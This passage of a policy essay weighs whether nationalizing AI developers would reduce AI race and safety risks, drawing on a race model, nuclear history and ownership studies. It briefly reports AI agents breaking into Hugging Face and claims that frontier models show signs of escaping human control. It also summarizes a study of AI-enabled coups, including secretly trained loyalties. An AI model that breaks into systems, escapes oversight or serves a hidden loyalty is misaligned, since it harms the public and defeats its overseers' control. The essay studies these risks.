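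If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, it is certain to win and its expected payoff is 0.9, which is more than 1 − e/2 whenever e is above 0.2. A team will therefore accept a one-in-ten chance of disaster even if it minds a rival's victory only slightly more than a fifth as much as the disaster.

The other team can make the same calculation. With e at 0.5, each team expects 0.75 if both take full care, but only 0.675 (0.9 × 0.75) if both cut to 0.9. Both are then worse off, but a team that returned to full care alone would lose the race and expect 0.45, so it would do better to cut again, to 0.8. Smaller cuts are worthwhile at even lower levels of enmity. Cutting alone from full care to 0.99 raises a team's expected result whenever e is above 0.02. Armstrong and colleagues find that if two teams know they are exactly equal, any enmity at all drives their safety to zero.

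The model doesn't depend on why the teams want to win. The paper calls a safe win "successful and profitable", but the payoff of 1 could also represent military supremacy or national prestige. A Marxist can accept the arithmetic and still object that the model takes e as given. If the company that comes second goes bankrupt, the market has made e high, and a different owner might lower it.

### Fewer teams, more enmity

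In one version of the model, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill matters more than haste.

Suppose there are n teams and one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting an equally careful rival win, so the cut gains it ε × se/µ. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases the cut only makes its AI more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

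s = µ/(en)

The risk of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least as large as en, the teams take full care and the risk is zero.

Nationalization would change both n and e. The table compares six companies with two national laboratories, one American and one Chinese, using invented values and a µ of 0.5.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Six companies | 0.5 | 83% |
| Two national laboratories | 0.5 | 50% |
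| Two national laboratories | 1 | 75% |
| Six companies | 0.2 | 58% |
| Two national laboratories | 0.8 | 69% |

For a given µ, the risk depends only on enmity (e) multiplied by the number of teams (n). Going from six teams to two therefore makes disaster less likely unless enmity at least triples, which supports the socialist case more than its critics might expect. If only the United States nationalized its companies, the number of teams would fall by less, because several Chinese companies would still be in the race.

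It's hard to say whether enmity would triple if states raced instead of companies. An executive whose company loses to another American company may lose money and pride, but will still live in the same country under the same laws. A government may think it would lose its independence if a foreign power won. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, sharing technology and building trust, and conclude that "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." A national laboratory run by a defence ministry would merge the teams, but it would probably share less technology and trust its rivals less.

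The leader's safety also depends on the size of its lead. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the model sets the leader's safety level at its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6. A national laboratory that pooled the staff and chips of several companies might have a longer lead and more time for tests, but one that lost its best engineers to private rivals abroad would have less.

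The model is very simple. It has a single finish line, whereas real developers release a new system every few months, and it assumes that teams know exactly how dangerous their own haste is. It shows that a race can happen without profit, but it can't be used to estimate how much of the current race comes from profit.

### What happened with nuclear weapons

The atomic bomb is a better test, because governments paid for it and profit had little to do with it. The chemical company DuPont, which built the plutonium works at Hanford, agreed to a fee of one dollar. Scientists urged the American government to begin work on the bomb because they feared Nazi Germany would get it first.

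By the end of 1944, captured papers had shown the Allies that Germany was not close to building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, but almost everyone else stayed. Robert Oppenheimer later testified that the scientists had never worked harder to speed up the project than after Germany surrendered in May 1945. They tested the bomb that July.

The Manhattan Project sped up after Germany, its only serious rival, had dropped out of the race. This was partly because the American government wanted to end the war with Japan quickly. Some officials were also thinking about the Soviet Union, and many of the scientists wanted to see whether the bomb would work. A public AI laboratory could have similar reasons to continue after its rivals had stopped.

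The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. That October a committee of scientists led by Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, but in January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to proceed. The American arsenal grew from about 170 warheads in 1949 to more than 31,000 in 1967, and the Soviet arsenal reached about 40,000 in 1986.

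The Cold War arms race is the strongest evidence that public owners can race. The Soviet Union had no private arms manufacturers, but its arsenal eventually grew larger than the American one. American arms manufacturers did make money from the arms race, and in 1961 President Eisenhower warned of the influence of a "military-industrial complex".

The nuclear build-up also casts doubt on one conclusion of Armstrong and colleagues' model, that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other's capabilities. A government that doesn't know what its enemy has may assume the worst and build more. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, when it had only a handful that could reach the United States.

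### Lenin and Luxemburg on rivalry between states

Marxists have long argued that capitalism also causes the rivalry between states. The best-known version is Vladimir Lenin's *Imperialism, the Highest Stage of Capitalism* (1917). Lenin argued that big firms absorb small ones until competition ends in monopoly. The monopolies merge with the banks and accumulate more capital than they can profitably invest at home, so they export it. Their governments seize territory to secure the markets, raw materials and safe investments they need abroad. By about 1900 the great powers had divided up the world, but they grew at different speeds, so the division soon stopped matching their strength. Lenin thought they could redraw it only by war.

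Rosa Luxemburg reached a similar conclusion in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913) by asking who buys all the goods. Workers cannot afford them all, and capitalists reinvest part of their profits instead of consuming them. She argued that capitalism therefore needs buyers outside itself, such as peasants and colonized peoples, and that the great powers fight over the regions where such buyers remain. She added that arms orders suit capital well because the state taxes millions of people whose purchases are small and unpredictable, and spends the money on one large, regular order.

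Many Marxists reject Luxemburg's claim that capitalism cannot supply its own buyers, but her point about arms orders can hold even if that claim is wrong. An AI company that loses money on its ordinary customers has good reason to want a defence ministry as a client, and to agree with the ministry that China is dangerous.

Lenin's theory fits some of the competition between the United States and China, since each government wants its own companies to lead a very profitable industry. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. But the best chip that Nvidia may sell to China is the H200, from its second tier. That restriction costs Nvidia sales, so the government was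 putting security ahead of the profits of one of the country's most valuable companies. A Leninist would say it was protecting American capital as a whole. But if that reply covers every case in which a state harms its own companies, no evidence could count against the theory.

The Soviet Union is a bigger problem for Leninists. Tony Cliff, a British Trotskyist, answered in the late 1940s that it was state capitalist, not socialist, because military competition with the West forced its rulers to accumulate capital as relentlessly as any capitalist. If he was right, the theory survives, but most of the objection stands, because a foreign rival can make a state without shareholders behave like a company.

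States that called themselves socialist also fought each other. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, when both countries had nuclear weapons. The socialist historian E. P. Thompson argued in 1980 that the arms race had gained its own momentum in both the Western and Soviet blocs, and that neither side's economic interests could explain this momentum.

If Lenin was right, taking over the AI companies in one country would not end the race. Socialists would have to win in all the leading powers, as Trotskyists have always said. That position is consistent, but following it would offer little protection if dangerous systems arrive within a few years.

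### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US defence department gave critics of state control a more recent example. Anthropic's contract with the department already included limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In January, according to ASIS International's *Legal Report*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on the terms of all the department's AI contracts. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the department wanted the right to "any lawful use". When Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk in early March, which shut it out of military contracts.

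After Anthropic sued, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of two parallel designations in August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full appeals court to rehear the case.

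In this dispute the state wanted to remove a restriction that the company wanted to keep. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, so profit was a reason to give in. Anthropic could also take the government to court, which a national laboratory under the defence secretary could hardly have done. The laboratory's director would probably have had to obey or resign.

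Socialists can point out that Anthropic's refusal protected people less than it seems to. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon during the dispute, so a competitor was ready to replace Anthropic. Hendrix's *A Timeline of the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute*, citing press reports, records that Claude also remained in use in the war on Iran. And Anthropic said in March that operational decisions belonged to the military, not to any private company, so it never claimed the right to object to particular targets.

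They can also reply that nobody on the left wants Hegseth to run the laboratory. Congress could write both of Anthropic's limits into a public laboratory's charter so that no defence secretary could drop them alone. The left-wing blogger who proposes a national laboratory adds that the president already controls AI in practice, since the armed forces and immigration authorities use it, and that the real choice is between democratic institutions and an unchecked executive. This describes 2026 fairly, but it makes the case depend on reforming the American state first. The blogger admits that this might even require packing the Supreme Court, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies.

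### Whether a treaty needs public ownership

The same blogger argues that some form of nationalization is a precondition for negotiating a credible slowdown with China. A government that promises to limit AI has to know what its own developers are doing, be able to stop them, and convince the other side that it can. Laws such as New York's RAISE Act mostly require companies to provide documents and reports, which the blogger thinks is too weak a basis for an agreement in which each country fears the other will cheat. Public control would let officials monitor the work directly. It could also set a precedent for international control of the industry and help share its benefits abroad.

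Governments need more power over AI companies than they have now to keep such a promise, but not necessarily ownership. International inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let Soviet inspectors monitor the gates of a missile factory in Utah owned by a private company, Hercules. The blogger's own milder proposal, to place officials inside private AI companies, would give a government much of the knowledge it needs.

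State ownership can even make cheating easier. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a state organization that employed tens of thousands of people and secretly developed biological weapons under cover of civilian research. The convention had no inspections, so the case doesn't show whether inspectors would have caught the program. But a government that owns the only laboratory and can imprison staff who talk is not obviously easier to trust than one that regulates several companies.

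Chemical inspections may also be a poor guide to AI because the Chemical Weapons Convention left companies free to sell nearly everything they made, whereas a limit on AI could take away a company's most valuable product. Private developers would lobby much harder against such a treaty, while a public laboratory with no sales to lose might not. Public ownership could therefore make an agreement easier to reach without being necessary for it.

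Arms control is also the left's best answer to people who think states cannot help racing. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles in 1972, and under the 1987 treaty they destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. The world's nuclear arsenals have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000. In the model's terms, the two governments agreed to be more careful than either would have been alone, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest the same for AI.

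Nuclear arms control was slow, however, and the first limits on arsenals came 27 years after Hiroshima. Inspectors can also count missiles much more easily than they can tell what a data centre is training. Several of the treaties have since ended, including New START, the last limit on the American and Russian arsenals, which expired in February 2026. This is consistent with Lenin's reply to the Marxist Karl Kautsky, who had suggested in 1914 that the capitalist powers might agree to exploit the world together. Lenin argued that such alliances could only be truces between wars. But some of the arms treaties lasted for decades, and even a ten-year truce would be very useful if AI researchers needed the time.

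The United States and China have begun to talk about AI while their leading AI companies are still private. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. AsiaOne reports that in November Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, quotes Trump as promising "joint guardrails" after that meeting. However, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows that the two leaders remained far apart on global measures.

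These agreements show that governments can start talks without nationalization. They are a weak test of the blogger's claim because they deal with what officials and soldiers do. Neither stops a company from training a model, so neither government has yet had to prove that it can control its developers.

### China as a test case

China might show whether a socialist state would be more careful. Its leaders now talk openly about losing control of AI. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence, quotes Xi's call in July 2026 to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

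The starkest warning came that November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide, 青原 (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay added that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

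The essay criticizes capital surprisingly little for a piece in a Communist journal. 青原 blames the loss of trust between the great powers on "certain countries" that treat AI as a security matter and impose export controls, plainly meaning the United States. 青原 proposes building trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health. 青原 wants AI to stay under human control but also wants companies to have room to experiment, and does not call for a slowdown. China Daily's opinion piece *Superintelligence development* (2026) had gone further that February, arguing that it was better "to slow down a bit" than to risk an irreversible disaster.

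An earlier article on *Qiushi*'s website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟, 2026), comes closer to the Western left. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 钟 blamed the American habit of letting the market lead AI development and paying too little attention to safety. But 钟 also criticized Europe's strict rules for holding back innovation, and asked the leading companies to be prudent without suggesting that they be taken over.

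Private companies build most of China's best models too. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026), a Chinese survey of the industry, names Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu as the leaders. They released rival models within months of one another in 2026, let anyone download them, and charged a fraction of American prices. A hedge fund's founder started DeepSeek, and Zhipu is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. If competition for customers and capital makes American companies careless, it should make these companies careless too.

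China is therefore not a test of non-commercial control, and its companies' successes or failures would not be evidence for or against socialism. China is still evidence about states. Its government has far more power over its companies than the American government does. In 2020 it halted Ant Group's stock-market listing, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. It also requires developers to register chatbots before offering them to the public.

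A government with that much power could slow its AI companies down. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which is a step towards the intelligence explosion that *Qiushi* warned about. Beijing may think a slowdown would leave China further behind the United States. If so, private ownership of the companies is not what keeps China in the race.

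## Whether public bodies would run AI more safely

A government with no rival to beat could still run an AI laboratory badly or use it against its own citizens, as critics of public ownership warn. The warning about bad management is easier to check against evidence, because governments and companies have both run the same kinds of hazardous facilities for decades.

### Reactors, power plants and nursing homes

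In the late 1990s many American states opened their electricity markets to competition. Price-regulated utilities then sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to companies that had to sell power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared how safety changed at these reactors and at the rest over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, keeps a nationwide improvement from looking like an effect of the sales. The reactors that changed hands had fewer malfunctions that caused unplanned power changes, fewer fires and fewer serious penalties, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced more electricity.

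Hausman suggests that the new owners took more care because a breakdown cost them more. A reactor costs little to run once built, so most of the income lost on an idle day would have been profit. At $60 a megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $1.4 million in revenue each day it is idle. A utility could recover much of that loss through its regulated prices.

The improvement may have been smaller than it first appeared. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected problems in the data on emergency shutdowns and found a much weaker effect. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. But neither study found that the sales had made the reactors less safe.

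Hausman's study is weak evidence against public ownership, because shareholders already owned most of the utilities that sold their reactors. It is a better test of Marx's argument about competition. Competition did not have the effect Marx would have expected, but the result may not apply to AI. An accident at a reactor interrupts its owner's sales, whereas OpenAI went on selling ChatGPT after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

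Hausman also stresses that the result depends on a strict regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. An AI regulator with that power could give companies a similar reason to be careful. At its mid-2026 revenue, Anthropic would lose about $129 million for every day a regulator kept all its models off the market. Even so, Hausman could not measure the risk of a catastrophe.

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private owners of 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and of 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Public bodies owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. The comparison allowed for differences such as facility size, local poverty and state.

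| Outcome | Public owners compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Plant or hospital breaks clean-air rules during a year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Plant or hospital becomes a high-priority violator | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Water utility's health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Water utility's testing and reporting violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Regulator punishes a clean-air violation | 1% less likely | No |
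| Regulator fines a clean-air violator | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Regulator takes formal action over a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

Some of these gaps are small in absolute terms. Only about 11% of the plants and hospitals broke the clean-air rules in a given year, so a 9% increase adds about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included other kinds of polluting facilities, the difference in compliance with these rules was no longer significant.

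Konisky and Teodoro attribute the gaps to politics. A private company can often pay for a new filter by raising its prices, whereas a public manager has to persuade politicians to provide the money. Regulators are also reluctant to fine a public body, because the fine falls on the people they are supposed to protect, and they can hardly close it. The Environmental Protection Agency, as Konisky and Teodoro put it, could not threaten to put the US Navy out of business.

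A public body may also get the law changed. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court when its Tellico Dam conflicted with the Endangered Species Act, and then won an exemption from Congress. The political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal had already concluded in 1977 that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible." A national AI laboratory with allies in Congress might win exemptions too. But Konisky said that privatization was not the only solution, and suggested giving public agencies more help and stronger incentives to comply (Indiana University, *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, 2015).

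Nursing homes provide better evidence for the left. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied homes bought by private equity firms, which often buy companies with borrowed money and usually aim to resell them within a few years. The data covered 4.2 million short-stay patients and about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of those homes.

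A simple comparison showed that deaths during the stay or in the next 90 days rose by about 2% after private equity bought a home. But the homes also began to admit healthier patients, which hid some of the harm. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used the fact that patients tend to choose the nearest home, so whether they go to one owned by private equity depends partly on distance, which has little to do with their health. This method put the increase in deaths at 11%. The paper's figures imply that about 15 in every 100 patients would have died anyway, so the increase is one or two more deaths per 100 patients.

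After private equity firms bought nursing homes, nursing assistants spent 3% less time with each patient, and the homes' interest payments more than tripled. Patients could not easily judge the care, and the government provided about three-quarters of the average home's revenue, so a home could cut staff without losing much business. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, estimated 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years.

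Gupta and colleagues compared these homes with other for-profit homes, not public ones. Their result shows that a stronger push for profit can kill people, but not that the state would have cared for the patients better. It is a reason to care which private investors control an AI company, as well as whether any do.

The three findings are compatible if safety depends on who loses when something goes wrong. The owner of a competitive reactor loses money when the plant shuts down. A nursing home's owner can save money by providing worse care, and a public water utility that breaks the rules may lose very little. AI that flatters its users is a bit like a bad nursing home, because the customer may not notice the harm. A cyberattack is more like pollution, because it harms strangers. But the private companies in the pollution study behaved better under a regulator that inspected and fined them,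 and AI companies do not yet have such a regulator. The study therefore suggests that a public laboratory would be harder to regulate than a company, but it does not suggest that an unregulated company would be safer.

Voters may not be more careful owners than shareholders. The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Power* summarizes law professor Mark Ramseyer's argument that government ownership would not make nuclear plants safer, because most voters would enjoy the benefits while a minority of taxpayers paid most of the bills. Payments from an AI wealth fund could have a similar effect. But the argument is weak for a catastrophe that kills everyone, because voters could not leave the harm to other taxpayers.

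### When the state judges its own safety

The Soviet state designed, built, ran and inspected the nuclear plant at Chernobyl in Ukraine. The plant's managers had no shareholders hurrying them, but they did have production targets. At the end of 1983 they declared the fourth reactor complete, in time to meet the annual plan, although it had not passed a test of whether its turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps in a blackout. They tried the test again in April 1986. An electricity controller delayed it by about ten hours because Kyiv needed the power, so the less prepared night shift ran it.

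The operators switched off safety systems and withdrew nearly all the control rods, which slow the nuclear reaction. When they pressed the emergency button to put the rods back, their graphite tips briefly sped the reaction up, and the reactor exploded. Soviet designers had known about this fault since at least 1983, when it appeared in tests at a reactor in Lithuania, but they had not fixed it or made sure operators understood the danger. The nuclear inspectorate was new and had little power over the ministries in charge. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months. The government told the public two days after the explosion, once a Swedish plant had detected the radiation.

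Chernobyl shows that deadlines and secrecy can cause a disaster even without a profit motive. The Soviet Union was a dictatorship, as a socialist can point out, but the United States made some of the same mistakes at its nuclear weapons plants. The government owned these plants, set most of their safety rules and judged whether they complied. In December 1949 the plutonium works at Hanford deliberately released several hundred times as much radioactive iodine as the Three Mile Island accident did in 1979, so that the military could practise detecting Soviet plants. People living downwind did not learn of the release until 1986.

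The Energy Department, which later took over the plants, argued that the federal hazardous waste law did not apply to them. A court rejected that argument in 1984. Five years later the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for warheads. Its operator, Rockwell, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million.

Rockwell was a private contractor, so profit played some part in this. But the government wrote the contracts and had rewarded production more than safety. After the raid, the energy secretary ordered that at least 51% of contractors' bonuses depend on safety, health and the environment. A public laboratory that hired companies to train its models could make the same mistake if it paid them mainly for more capable models.

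The Atomic Energy Commission, which some supporters of nationalization cite as a model, had a similar conflict of interest. From 1954 it had to promote civilian nuclear power and also protect the public from it. *Book Review*, an essay on the nuclear safety history *Safe Enough?*, explains that the commission had no past accidents to learn from, a problem AI regulators would recognize. Its staff instead imagined the worst accident that might realistically happen and asked designers to prove that their reactors could cope with it. This was a sensible way to begin, but the commission judged the proof and also wanted more reactors. By the early 1970s, some of its own experts doubted that emergency cooling systems would work, and it discouraged them from speaking out.

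In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Hausman credits with keeping reactor owners careful, took over the regulation of civilian plants, and another agency took over research and weapons. The weapons plants therefore went without an outside regulator for much longer than the private power stations did.

A separate body should decide whether a public AI laboratory's models are safe enough to train or release, and it should not lose money or prestige if it stops a project. Private AI companies also do badly by this standard, because in late 2026 they still make most of these decisions themselves. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders want Congress to oversee public laboratories, but Congress would also fund them and could come to want results. Their plan would be safer if a body independent of both approved the models.

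Separating the two roles was not enough by itself. A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, four years after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits protest movements with any real safety culture in the American industry, because activists learned enough engineering and law to find the faults in particular plants. Outsiders could do the same with AI only if the laboratory published its tests. In 1992 Congress adopted another partial solution by letting states fine federal facilities over hazardous waste. State officials have less reason than federal ones to protect a federal laboratory.

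### Pay, secrecy and expertise

The R Street Institute doubts that the government could run AI companies at all. Its *Sanders’ Soviet approach to AI a failure in-the-making* (2026) argues that officials know less about the technology than its pioneers, and that Soviet planners fell behind in computing and had to copy American machines. The argument is unfair to the American government, which paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, and for the network that grew into the internet. It is also mainly about progress rather than safety, and slow progress could even make AI safer if nobody else were allowed to build frontier AI.

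Pay is a more serious problem. Most US federal civil servants cannot earn more than about $200,000 a year, while Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Governments have ways around this. Contractors run the US nuclear weapons laboratories partly so that the laboratories can hire outside civil service rules, and Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind who could have earned more by staying. But the institute needs far fewer people to test models than a national laboratory would need to build them.

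Officials may also interfere for reasons unrelated to safety. The R Street Institute cites OECD reports that politically motivated interference harms state-owned companies and leaves it unclear who is responsible. It also notes that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. Similarly, if a pause in AI development threatened thousands of jobs at a data centre, the local member of Congress would probably oppose it.

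Secrecy would make such decisions harder to challenge. Apertus is open, but a government would probably classify much of a frontier laboratory's work, partly with good reason, since criminals and foreign armies could use it. Staff who warned the public might then go to prison. Companies keep secrets too, but their employees signed the July letter on slowing AI development, and journalists obtained OpenAI's emails about safety warnings. Both would have been much harder in a classified laboratory.

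The left's best answer to doubts about government competence is that governments lost their expertise by outsourcing the work. In *The Big Con* (2023), the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue that when a government keeps hiring consultants, it stops learning how to do things itself and eventually cannot tell whether the consultants are any good. They contrast this with NASA in the 1960s, whose head of procurement feared that an agency without its own engineers would fall for "brochuremanship", meaning companies' skill at selling themselves.

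The outsourcing argument explains why a government might be incompetent now but could become competent again. It also applies to regulation, since an official who cannot judge a company's safety tests makes a poor inspector. But rebuilding expertise takes years, and a government that took over OpenAI next month would depend on the people already there. The argument therefore supports starting with a small public laboratory or a well-staffed regulator before trying to run the whole industry.

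### A single project and the seizure of power

A competent public laboratory might be more dangerous than an incompetent one if the wrong people controlled it. The law professor Ilya Somin raises this objection to the Sanders plan in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), where he warns that the plan would give the government dangerous control over a vital industry and compares it to Trump's policies. He also argues that taking half of a company's shares violates the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes. If the courts agreed, the fund's $7 trillion of shares would cost roughly what the federal government spends in a year.

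David Sacks, Trump's adviser, warns that nationalization would speed up a fusion of corporations and government that is already under way. The R Street Institute quotes him as fearing a "Central Government AI" with even greater power over information and behaviour. A government that owned the most popular chatbot could make it praise the president or avoid an embarrassing subject without banning anything, and many users might not notice.

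Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a worse possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought: AI could help someone seize a country. They point out that a would-be dictator needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and that coups often fail because such people refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove this protection.

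Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could train a secret loyalty into a system, which would appear to serve everyone until it was used to take power. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that was much better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons. A single national project would make exclusive access much more likely, because no rival laboratory would have a comparable system to detect a plot or defend against it. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise against centralizing AI development unless it is needed to reduce other risks.

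The warning that leaders could use AI to seize power also applies to company executives, so it does not defend the existing owners. A private monopoly would carry the same risk, and its leaders would be unelected. But the warning conflicts with one of the best arguments for nationalization. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, merging the competing teams makes a disaster less likely. Merging them also removes the rivals that could stop one team from seizing power. Whether a reader prefers one laboratory or several may therefore depend on whether they worry more about misalignment or dictatorship.

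Dividing control within one laboratory might reduce both dangers. Its rules could require several people to approve any change to a model's instructions, give Congress and the courts access to records of how officials used it, and have engineers train it to refuse illegal orders. Suppose an illegal order needs the consent of five officials, and each has a one-in-five chance of giving it. The chance that all five agree is

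(1/5)⁵ = 1/3,125

The calculation assumes that the five decide independently. If the president can dismiss anyone who refuses and appoint someone more willing, the five signatures offer little more protection than one.

### *Trump v. Slaughter* and the Sanders commission

To prevent this, Sanders's bill would protect the members of the fund's commission from dismissal without good cause. Congress gave the same protection to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, in 1914. In March 2025 Trump dismissed its two remaining Democrats anyway, without claiming they had done anything wrong, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

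On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who uses it. The ruling overturned what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that Congress had relied on to create independent agencies.

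The Court did not precisely define executive power, so supporters of the Sanders bill could argue that the commission would be a shareholder rather than a regulator. The majority left open whether the Federal Reserve, the central bank, might be an exception because it follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States. The federal government owned a fifth of the First Bank, which gives some support to comparing it with the commission. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the Court also voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, keep her job while her case continued.

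The argument would probably fail because the bill puts the fund inside the Treasury and tells the commission to promote public safety and workers' welfare, which looks much more like carrying out government policy than like banking. The commission also could not easily claim that its powers were only partly executive, because Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Court had abandoned that idea long ago, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

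If a court removed the commissioners' protection from dismissal, it would probably leave the rest of the law in force, as the Supreme Court did with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2020. The fund would then keep its half of every large AI company, and the president would control the fund's votes. If four of the seven commissioners opposed the president, dismissing them would leave three allies in charge, unless the commission needed more than three members to make a decision. The fund would still be one vote short of a majority on each company's board, but the American Action Forum suggests that fear of government retaliation could make other directors change their positions.

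Sanders could reduce this danger by adding a clause that returned the shares or suspended their votes if the courts struck down the commission's independence. Congress could also keep some of the power itself. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* reports that Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. Such an agency could inspect a laboratory and publish its findings, but it could not enforce the law, because an earlier ruling stops Congress from giving executive power to officials it controls.

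*Slaughter* also weakens the lesson of the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress can still put a laboratory and its regulator in separate agencies, but the president could probably now dismiss the heads of both. Regulation of private companies has the same problem, since a president who wanted a model released could replace a regulator who objected.

None of this will surprise socialists who distrust the existing state. The World Socialist Web Site's *Supreme Court backs Trump purge of regulatory agencies* (2026) emphasizes that the ruling spared the Federal Reserve. Fred Block, who thinks governments must keep investors confident, might add that investors care more about the central bank's independence than the FTC's. For people who want workers to control AI, the ruling is another reason not to give that control to the federal government.

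### Control without ownership

Supporters of public ownership can reply that the president already controls private AI, as the Commerce Department's withdrawal order and the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic show. The R Street Institute itself complains that Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened the licences of private broadcasters over their coverage of the Iran war.

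This reply partly answers critics who write as if private ownership kept the government out. The government's existing methods are also subject to few rules, whereas under the Sanders bill the commissioners would at least need Senate approval and have duties set by law.

But a government has less power over a company it can only pressure than over a laboratory it can give orders to. Anthropic had its own money and lawyers to fight the Pentagon in court, which made the dispute public. If the president could dismiss the head of the only laboratory, people might never hear that anyone had objected.

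Public ownership would be strongest on this point if several laboratories answered to different governments. The president cannot dismiss the officials of California or New York, so a laboratory owned by a group of states would fall outside *Slaughter*. It would need a lot of money, and several such laboratories might race one another unless the states agreed on common limits. The Commerce Department could still order a state laboratory to withdraw a model, as it did with Anthropic, but the states could challenge the order in court.

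## Misalignment, and why much of the left has dismissed it

Dividing control of AI among several governments protects people only if the AI does what those governments tell it. A misaligned system would pursue aims that none of them chose. This risk should worry socialists who hope to take over the laboratories, but many writers on the left regard it as a fantasy.

### Models that do not understand

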